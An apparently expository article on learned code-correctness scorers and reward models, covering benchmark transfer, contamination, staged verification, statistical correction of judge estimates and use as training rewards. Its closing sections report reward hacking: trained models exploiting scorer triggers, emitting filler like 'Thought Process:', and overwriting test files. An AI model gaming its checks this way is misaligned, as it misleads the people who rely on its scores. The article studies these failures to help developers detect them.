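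$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} - \text{pass@}1}{\text{pass@}N - \text{pass@}1}$$

### CodeScore on two other benchmarks

Dong and colleagues trained CodeScore on APPS-Eval and then tried it on HE-Eval, built from HumanEval, and MBPP-Eval. The correlations in this table are Spearman correlations with the pass ratio on the extended test suites:

| | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
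|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScore's training on this benchmark | Full | Fine-tuning | None |
| CodeBLEU | 0.153 | 0.290 | 0.331 |
| CodeScore, with description and reference | 0.704 | 0.603 | 0.660 |
| Original tests (13, 3 and 8 per problem) | 0.411 | 0.683 | 0.698 |
| Average pass ratio | 0.179 | 0.289 | 0.370 |
| Programs that pass every test | 0.1% | 7.6% | 15.9% |

HE-Eval is the only dataset that tests transfer to a new benchmark, and CodeScore did fairly well there, with twice CodeBLEU's correlation. HE-Eval also includes programs by generators missing from the other two datasets, namely StarCoder, CodeLlama and GPT-4. But while CodeScore beat the original tests on APPS-Eval, eight real tests ranked the HE-Eval programs slightly better than it did. On MBPP-Eval, three tests beat CodeScore even after it was fine-tuned on 15,679 labelled programs from that benchmark.

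CodeScore's rankings transferred better than its absolute scores. On HE-Eval, it predicted an average pass ratio of 0.473, but the true average was 0.370. The original HumanEval tests overestimated the average even more, at 0.599. CodeScore's average error on HE-Eval was 0.218, about twice the 0.104 on APPS-Eval. Anyone who used APPS-Eval to choose a cutoff for accepting programs, such as a score above 0.8, would therefore have to choose it again for HumanEval.

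### Why scores from different benchmarks don't compare

CodeScore's correlation is higher on HE-Eval, where it had no training, than on MBPP-Eval, where it had some. This doesn't mean that the fine-tuning did harm, because a correlation also depends on how much the pass ratios vary. Suppose a metric's score is the true pass ratio plus an error unrelated to it. If σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of each, the Pearson correlation is

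$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{ratio}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ratio}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}}$$

A metric whose errors have a spread of 0.2 on two benchmarks is equally accurate on both, but its correlation is 0.83 on the one where pass ratios have a spread of 0.3 and 0.45 on the one where they have a spread of 0.1.

Other measures have the same problem. With pass-or-fail labels, the share of correct programs limits the Spearman correlation that even a perfect metric can reach, and best-of-N accuracy rises with the generator's ability. The table above supports comparing methods within a column, but not CodeScore's results across the row.

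Campos and colleagues provide an example with AUC. They had models write programs and then judge their own work with a single "Yes" or "No". They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each program was correct. The untrained baseline was the probability that the model gave to "Yes". LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use libraries. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

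| Tested on | Probe trained on the same benchmark | Probe trained on the other benchmark | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |

The probe trained on LiveCodeBench dropped from 0.844 to 0.656 when tested on BigCodeBench. Most of the drop came from BigCodeBench being harder, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688 there. Transfer in the other direction was much worse. The probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, well below the 0.815 that the model's own "Yes" probability achieved without any training.

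Even the high AUCs depended heavily on differences between problems. In the experiments on three languages, a probe using Qwen3-Coder's activations from before the model had written any code had an AUC of 0.891, and one that also used the finished program had an AUC of 0.886. The first probe can't choose between two attempts at the same problem, but it can identify problems that the model tends to fail. The effect was smaller for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, where the AUC was 0.720 with the problem alone and 0.851 with the program.

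### Reward models against a majority vote

Orlanski and colleagues trained their two reward models on CodeContests and GSM8K, then used them on HumanEval and MBPP as well. In each case the reward model chose among 64 programs by Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, and these are the percentages of problems where the choice was correct:

| Method | CodeContests | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.6 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 66.4 |
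| Reward model, 500 million parameters | 5.3 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 66.0 |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.3 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 69.7 |
| One test, then the most common program | 15.7 | – | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1 | – | 92.5 | 86.1 |
| Full test suite | 20.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 |

Both reward models beat the vote on the two benchmarks that supplied their training data, but lost to it on HumanEval. On MBPP, the smaller model did about as well as the vote, and the larger one beat it by 3.3 points. A single real test followed by a vote did better than either reward model on every benchmark where Orlanski and colleagues tried it.

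Part of the reason is that the vote is much stronger on HumanEval. It counts programs whose text is identical after automatic formatting, which happens often with short functions and rarely with long contest programs. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, and a generator that has memorised a solution will tend to repeat it, which would help the vote further. The reward models were also scoring a different kind of program, since CodeContests solutions print their answers and HumanEval solutions are functions that return them. The results don't show how much each of these factors contributed, but a developer would have done better on HumanEval without the reward model.

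### New programming languages

Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler on Python programs and tested it on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five languages. Qwen3-8B wrote eight programs per problem. The table compares CodeScaler's choices with those of SkyworkRM, the general-purpose reward model from which its training started:

| Language | One attempt | Best of 8, SkyworkRM | Best of 8, CodeScaler |
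|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| C++ | 28.0% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Java | 26.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Go | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

CodeScaler improved on a single attempt in every language, by an average of 4.4 points. Zhu and colleagues say this is because it learned about correctness instead of Python syntax. But SkyworkRM gained 3.7 points without CodeScaler's extra training on code, so most of the ability to judge other languages predates that training. With 164 problems per language, CodeScaler's lead over SkyworkRM is about three problems in Java and one or none in each other language.

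The figures for single attempts are also strangely low. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's Python problems with one attempt in 2021, and Qwen3-8B is a far more recent model. Many of its programs may have failed because of the prompt or the way the harness extracted the code. If so, a reward model could gain several points just by ranking complete, well-formatted answers higher. Results for a few real tests or a majority vote on the same programs would have made the gain easier to interpret.

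Campos and colleagues found larger drops in performance between languages. The probe's AUC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.878 when the training and test programs were in the same language and 0.790 when they weren't. For gpt-oss-20b it fell from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as the untrained baseline's 0.691. The baseline's AUC barely changed with the language.

These AUCs pool programs from different problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only attempts at the same problem, every method's AUC in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. They recommend using such predictors to decide which problems need checking, but consider them poorly suited to choosing among attempts at one problem.

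### Code from other generators

A metric also has to stay accurate as the models whose code it scores improve. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained judges on programs by four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and tested the judges on new problems. One test set contained programs by larger models from the same four families, such as Llama 3.1 70B. Another used programs by the same small models, but the wrong programs were nearly right. A third contained programs edited to mislead the judge. The table gives the share of program lists in which the judge found the one correct program. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

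| Judge size (parameters) | Same generators | Larger generators | Nearly correct programs | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

The largest judge dropped only 4.3 points when the generator changed, but 21.2 points on nearly correct programs. The test with larger generators is mild, because the only wrong programs Venkatkrishna and colleagues included were ones that passed at most half the tests. In practice, a stronger generator also tends to make subtler mistakes, so a user would face a new generator and harder programs to judge at the same time. CodeJudgeBench gives an idea of the effect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was far worse at judging its own programs than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

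Orlanski and colleagues' larger reward model remained effective when the generator changed size. It was trained only on programs by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder. On CodeContests, its choices among that generator's programs were correct 31% as often as the full test suite's, compared with 40% for the 14-billion-parameter version. However, all the generators and reward models belong to the Qwen family, so this doesn't test transfer to generators with a different coding style.

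Venkatkrishna and colleagues also had 21 judges choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random selection would have been correct 15.6% of the time and perfect selection 26.2%. The judges were correct between 16.6% and 24.8% of the time, so the worst closed 9% of the gap between random and perfect selection and the best closed 87%. The best judge's result is impressive for a new benchmark, but the programs came from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which also supplied some of the training data.

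The larger generators in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and the two models Campos and colleagues tested date from 2025. A builder who wants to score code from the strongest models of late 2026 should repeat this split with those models.

### Repository attempts by another agent

Attempts by Qwen3-Coder are a weak test of SWE-RM's transfer, since Shum and colleagues also used that model to produce training data. Attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B are a better test because that model supplied none of the training data. When SWE-RM selected from 32 of its attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, the selected attempts solved 48.8% of the tasks. Of two verifiers from DeepSWE, an earlier project, the one that used a learned score reached 44.6% and the one that used model-written tests reached 44.2%.

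SWE-RM's AUC was 0.748 on attempts by the unfamiliar model, compared with 0.783 and 0.768 on those by the two versions of Qwen3-Coder. Its calibration error was 0.080, compared with 0.051 and 0.047. As with CodeScore, the score values lost more accuracy than the ranking did.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices when given more candidates, but training on more than about 25,000 did little to improve selection further. Calibration also improved with more data. A reward model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Some earlier verifiers had very little data by comparison. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on 2,636 attempts in 11 repositories, while SWE-RM's data covers about 170 repositories.

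It is less clear that mixing datasets helps. Shum and colleagues compared three collections of repository tasks, separately and together, using attempts by the smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and the larger one, Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Training data | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32 accuracy, Flash | Best-of-32 accuracy, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.076 | 0.048 | 61.2% | 71.8% |
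| SWE-smith | 0.033 | 0.039 | 58.4% | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.087 | 0.044 | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.138 | 0.107 | 59.6% | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.067 | 0.033 | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Using all three sources gave the same best-of-32 accuracy as SWE-rebench alone, with somewhat better calibration. But combining SWE-rebench with SWE-smith gave worse calibration than either did separately. Most of the differences in accuracy are within the two-point standard error for 500 tasks. The results favour choosing a good source over adding as many as possible.

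Context length also limits transfer, because a new agent may produce longer records than the verifier can read. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens increased the share of attempts that the reward model could score from 88.3% to 99.5%, and the share of tasks solved by the attempts it chose from 70.6% to 73.0%. Before using a verifier with a new agent, a developer should check how many of that agent's attempts fit within the verifier's context limit.

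### When the benchmark has leaked

All of SWE-RM's results on choosing attempts come from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which OpenAI found contamination. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models remember of the benchmark's tasks. Each model received a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, then the rest in stages. Human reviewers checked whether the model mentioned details it had not yet been given, such as the names of the affected files. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

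To test whether this memory raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files and identifiers, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fix. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The solve rates of the four models they tested as coding agents then fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect.

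Misleading names could make any repository harder to understand, even for a model that has not memorized it. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, whereas its score on SWE-bench Verified had dropped from 46.8% to 35.6% when the tasks were disguised.

The control is small, since 17.27% is only 19 tasks. A drop of the same proportion would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions the agent took is more convincing evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks but by only 8% on the new ones, as one would expect if the agent had already been familiar with the old repositories.

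Chen and colleagues tested agents that write patches, but a scorer built on a similar language model could also have memorized the official fixes. It could then compare a patch with the official fix instead of assessing whether the patch is correct. To check for this, a builder could score each patch in both the original repository and a disguised copy, using some old issues and some newer than the scorer. If disguising the repository lowers the AUC within each task only for the old issues, the scorer was probably relying on memory.

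## Using predictions and test runs together

A learned metric that makes too many mistakes to replace tests can still be useful alongside them. Tests can remove wrong programs before a reward model ranks the rest. A small sample of test runs can correct a metric's average score or show that a model in training has started to exploit the metric's errors.

### Choosing a program in stages

Staged verification starts with a cheap check on every candidate, discards the ones that fail, and ranks the survivors with a finer or costlier check. Orlanski and colleagues tried several first checks: a syntax check, Pylint, and the first one or ten tests. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model or a majority vote then chose among the survivors. These are the results on CodeContests with 64 candidates from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B:

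| First check | Choice among survivors | Correct choices | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reward model | 6.34% | 22.5 |
| Syntax | Reward model | 6.58% | 25.1 |
| Pylint | Reward model | 6.60% | 22.6 |
| One test | Reward model | 16.86% | 58.4 |
| Ten tests | Reward model | 18.06% | 65.8 |
| Ten tests | Most common program | 17.12% | 120.9 |
| Full test suite | – | 20.69% | 3.0 |

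Running ten tests first nearly tripled both the reward model's accuracy and its speed. The tests removed at least 90% of the candidates, so the reward model had far fewer programs to score. The syntax check and Pylint removed less than 3% on average and made little difference.

Most of the gain comes from the tests. A majority vote using the same ten tests reached 17.12% at nearly twice the throughput, and the reward model added only 0.94 percentage points. This difference is larger than the variation between the six trained copies of the reward model, whose average has a 95% confidence interval of 17.67% to 18.45%. With the stronger 14B generator, the reward model added 2.27 points, raising the score from 25.83% with the vote to 28.10%.

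On HumanEval, however, the vote scored higher, 92.46% to 90.05%, and on MBPP the two scored almost the same. The vote probably does better there because short functions are more likely to match exactly than long contest programs.

The tests in the first stage don't need careful selection. Orlanski and colleagues drew random subsets of the CodeContests tests and found that one subset filtered about as well as another.

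When a full test suite exists, the natural second stage is to run the remaining tests on the programs that passed the first ten, as Orlanski and colleagues suggest for future work. This would lose no accuracy, because a program that fails one of the first ten tests can't pass the whole suite, and it would skip most of the testing for at least 90% of the candidates. A reward model is more useful as the second stage when only a few tests exist or further runs are slow.

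### Bugs that reward models overrate

Orlanski and colleagues also examined programs that failed the first test even though the reward model had ranked them in the top 16 of 128. Three patterns were 20 to 46 times as common in these programs as in correct ones: loops that continue while a list has items left, arithmetic on very large integers, and removing items from a list while looping over it.

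The last of these is easy to miss when reading code. Suppose a Python program loops over the list 2, 4, 5 and removes the even numbers. When it removes the 2, the 4 moves into the first position, but the loop goes on to the second position and skips the 4. The program returns 4, 5 instead of 5.

The reward model also overrates programs that use `/` where they need `//`. In Python, `7 // 2` gives 3, while `7 / 2` gives 3.5. Even `8 / 2` gives 4.0, so a program may print "4.0" when the test expects "4", or crash when it uses the result as a position in a list. This mistake appeared in 2.9% of all CodeContests candidates and 3.4% of those in the reward model's top 16, so the model evidently didn't penalise it. Running a single test can reveal the mistake, even though it changes only one character of the program.

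These patterns explain only some of the reward model's mistakes. The five patterns that Orlanski and colleagues counted on CodeContests appear in at most a tenth of the top-ranked programs, and the reward model ranked one of them, sorting without a key, lower than average.

They also report that programs removed by tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128, compared with 97 for those removed by the syntax check, and conclude that the reward model ranked the programs that failed tests about 31 places too high. The averages don't support this well, because ten tests remove at least 90% of the candidates on CodeContests, and a group that large must have an average rank between about 58 and 71 however the reward model orders the candidates. The rise in accuracy from 6.34% to 18.06% is much better evidence that the model's first choice is often a program that a quick test would reject.

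### Learned scores against generated tests

For a new issue in a repository, there may be no tests to run first. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with two methods that have a model write tests and then rank an agent's attempts by the results. They also included two older learned verifiers. Each method chose among 32 attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task:

| Method | Basis for the choice | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
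|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, test component | Generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned score | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, learned component | Learned score | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Learned score | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM was the only method that clearly improved on a single attempt by the stronger agent. It could not outperform the benchmark's official tests, because they define success here and would find a successful attempt whenever one existed. The execution-based methods had only tests written by a model, which can be unreliable. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, even GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected about half of the correct patches.

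That weakness also makes it risky to filter patches with generated tests first, since a wrong test would permanently remove good patches. Using the tests to raise or lower a patch's score would be safer. DeepSWE was designed to combine its two components, but the table lists them separately, so it doesn't show how SWE-RM compares with the combination or whether generated tests would improve SWE-RM's choices.

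### Correcting a benchmark estimate

Estimating a model's pass rate on a benchmark doesn't require a correct verdict on every program, because a random sample of test runs can reveal the metric's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Suppose a model has written 20,000 programs, and the budget covers testing 500 of them:

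1. An LLM judge assesses all 20,000 programs and accepts 62%.
2. The harness tests a random sample of 500, and 50% pass.
3. The judge accepted 60% of that same sample, so it overestimated the sample's pass rate by 10 percentage points.
4. Subtracting this error from the overall figure gives 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.52.

If *f* is the judge's prediction for a program and *Y* is its test result, the estimate is

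$$\hat{\theta} = \text{average of } f \text{ over all } N \text{ programs} \;-\; \text{average of } (f - Y) \text{ over the } n \text{ tested programs}$$

The method also works with predicted probabilities or pass ratios. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in its subscript. The first term is the uncertainty about the judge's average error, and it usually dominates because *n* is much smaller than *N*. A judge that is always 10 points too high would add nothing to this term, because subtraction removes a constant error completely. Errors that vary from one program to the next widen the interval.

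Say the judge accepted 90% of the correct programs in the sample and 30% of the incorrect ones, so it agreed with the tests on 80%. The variances are then 0.19 and 0.24, and the interval is 0.52 ± 0.039. The 500 test results alone would give 0.50 ± 0.044. Here is how the benefit depends on the judge, assuming a pass rate of 50% and, in the first and last rows, equal numbers of errors in each direction:

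| Judge agrees with tests on | 95% interval with 500 test runs | Test runs needed without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | ±0.024 | 1,640 |
| 80% | ±0.039 | 640 |
| 70% | ±0.049 | 410 |

With a judge that is right 80% of the time, 20,000 verdicts save only about 140 test runs. The 70% judge makes the estimate less precise than the 500 test results would be by themselves. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight λ, which depends on their quality. For a simple average, the estimate becomes

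$$\hat{\theta} = 0.50 + \lambda\,(0.62 - 0.60)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge. For the 80% judge, the best weight is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 0.512 ± 0.035.

The tested sample has to be random. If an engineer tests only the repositories that are easy to install, the judge's average error there may not apply to the rest. The sample also can't include programs used to train the judge or adjust its prompt, because the judge's error on those would understate its error on other programs. The method corrects the estimate towards the test results, so any bias from a weak test suite remains.

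### Why an uncorrected score can misrank models

A judge can misrank models if it overrates some more than others. In this invented example, the judge has more trouble spotting model A's mistakes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 55% |
| Correct programs accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Incorrect programs accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Judge's estimate of the pass rate | 60% | 54% |

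Model B is better, but the judge ranks it lower, and scoring more programs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. *DevBench* (2026), a code generation benchmark, shows how style can cause such errors. In 50 cases where its LLM judge disagreed with human annotators, the judge scored 31 too high. In 12 of those 31, it rewarded code that the task didn't need, such as extra helper functions. This would favor a model that tends to add such code over one that writes only what the task requires.

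An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates directly. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it amounts to

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. Applying the judge's rates for model A to A's score gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50, which is correct.

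*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that measuring these rates once and reusing them for every model requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them. Applying A's rates to model B would give (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.40, which is further from the true 0.55 than the uncorrected 0.54. The estimator also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. For GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on Python functions in 2025, the difference was 0.11, so a one-point error in the share accepted would become a nine-point error in the pass rate.

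A fair comparison needs a tested sample of code from each model, preferably on the same problems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected score. If the intervals for two models overlap heavily, the evaluator needs more test runs before ranking them.

### Learned scores as training rewards

When developers use a scorer only to pick a program, overrating a buggy one leads to one bad choice. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake rewards the model for the bug, so the model produces it more often and receives more undeserved rewards. Training can therefore exploit scoring errors that were rare in the scorer's original evaluation. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while actual performance falls. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores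 well.

Zhu and colleagues got good results with CodeScaler despite this risk. They trained two Qwen3 base models on three datasets, using either test results or CodeScaler as the reward. The figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
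| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler had the higher average in all six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail. On KodCode and rStarCoder, CodeScaler may also have done better because its training labels came from better tests. It learned from DeepCoder's curated tests, while the competing reward came from tests written by models.

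CodeScaler can also score solutions to problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 new problems and added them to DeepCoder's 24,000. Training the 8B model on the larger set raised its average from 38.56 to 39.60, a modest gain for nearly twice as many problems.

### Protecting a reward model from invalid code

A test run automatically fails a program with a syntax error, but a reward model may give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept an answer only if it has exactly one code block and the code parses as valid Python. Anything else gets a reward of 0. If *r* is CodeScaler's raw score, valid programs get

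$$\text{reward} = \ln(1 + e^{r})$$

This reward is always positive, so even the worst valid program scores above an invalid one. The formula barely changes high scores and turns strongly negative ones into rewards just above 0.

Two older reward models did much worse on the DeepCoder problems. The 8B model averaged 29.33 when trained with SkyworkRM and 33.19 with AceCodeRM, compared with 37.01 with tests. Adding the reward formula and the checks for invalid code raised SkyworkRM's result to about 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised it by another 6.6 points, so the better reward model mattered more than those two additions.

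On the larger set of 44,000 problems, training with SkyworkRM collapsed. The model's answers became extremely long and its rewards fell rapidly. Because the rewards fell, this looks more like unstable training than a model exploiting its scorer. Training with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but the model got steadily worse.

SkyworkRM's problems as a training reward would have been hard to predict from how well it picks programs. It averaged 41.17 when choosing the best of eight programs, compared with 38.16 for the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler. But when the two were used as training rewards, CodeScaler's result was 35.40 and SkyworkRM's was 29.33. SkyworkRM's improved result of 32.0 is still lower than CodeScaler's, so the safeguards don't explain the whole difference.

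### Combining the two rewards

Shum and colleagues used both kinds of feedback to train a coding agent on repository issues. SWE-RM scores each attempt between 0 and 1, and the test result determines what to add to that score:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patch resolves the issue | 1 + score |
| The agent finishes, but the patch fails | score |
| The agent doesn't finish | −0.5 + score |

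A failed patch never gets a higher reward than a successful one, even if SWE-RM scores it too high. But if every patch for an issue fails, the agent would get the same reward for each one from test results alone. With SWE-RM's scores, a failed patch that scores 0.6 gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.1. The same applies when every patch succeeds.

The combined reward produced an agent that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The gap is only about 15 of the 500 tasks, but the combination also won on four other benchmarks:

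| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

With SWE-RM alone, progress was faster at first but slowed later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to mistakes in its scores. Tests alone gave less feedback early on, and progress plateaued sooner than with the two combined.

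An agent could still exploit the combined reward. If it never solves an issue, only SWE-RM's score distinguishes its finished patches, so it could learn to write incorrect patches that look convincing. Posterior-GRPO avoids this by adding its learned reward only after a program passes its tests, but the learned reward then can't help when every program fails. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than 50 papers and recommend basing rewards on tests wherever they exist, with learned scores as a supplement.

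### How much noise training can tolerate

Even a scorer with many errors can be a useful training reward if it accepts correct programs more often than incorrect ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for GRPO, a common training method that compares each program's reward with the average for its group. They summarise the scorer's errors with Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

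For a scorer that accepts or rejects each program, the average reward is TPR for correct programs and FPR for incorrect ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so learning depends on the difference, *J* = TPR − FPR. If a judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, *J* is 0.6, whereas perfect tests would have a *J* of 1. A judge that accepts everything never rejects a correct program, but its *J* is 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

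GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. If *p* is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, the share changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Wrong programs become rarer when *J* is positive and more common when it is negative. The rate of change is zero when *p* is 1, so a model that never solves a problem can't learn to solve it this way, even with perfect tests.

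Rad and colleagues confirmed that learning changes direction at *J* = 0 by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial scoring errors. In theory, noise with a positive *J* only slows learning, and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy, but real training runs end before that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in this experiment, at *J* = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8% without errors.

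Plesner and colleagues found more tolerance for wrong test results when they trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of programs. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score late in training was within 1 percentage point of its score with correct results. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

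Reversing a whole group is fairly mild noise. It exactly reverses the intended update for that problem, so if 30% of groups are reversed, the average update still points in the right direction at 40% of its normal strength. Errors in individual programs can scramble the order within a group. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with individual programs reversed, compared with 0.900 for correct results. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn to rely on a particular mistake.

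Real test suites make the same mistakes every time, but weak tests aren't always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on MBPP's original tests, which accept some programs that a larger suite rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit could identify in advance. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

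### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a scorer's errors matters more than their rate. A model can learn to exploit errors that have a consistent trigger, but not random ones. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems gave undeserved rewards whenever "python" appeared in an answer. The model learned to use the trigger, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

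LLM judges can have triggers like this. In another study in the survey, a judge tended to accept answers that began with phrases typical of careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In one of Plesner and colleagues' own runs, a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the real test score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652.

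In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that decided the outcome. One faulty scorer checked whether the named features were sufficient to explain the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to name almost every feature. The faulty score reached 0.940 while the true score dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

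Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements predicted the kind of failure, but its severity varied between repeated experiments. The task wasn't code generation, but the check is easy to adapt. A developer can give the reward model pairs of a correct program and an incorrect one that is longer, has reassuring comments or solves a different problem, then count how often it prefers the incorrect one.

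Tests need similar scrutiny. In one audit covered by Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker searched for incorrect patches that passed the tests and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. Other studies describe models overwriting test files they had access to, so the model being trained shouldn't be able to edit its own tests.

The scorer's error rates can change as the model improves, so checking it only before training isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a scorer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Researchers can catch such changes by regularly running trusted tests on a random sample of the model's current programs and comparing the results with the learned scores. If the scores rise while the test results don't, they should stop training and repair the reward.

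Occasionally replacing the faulty reward with a correct one may not fix the problem. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker at every tenth training step helped in the milder cases, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.
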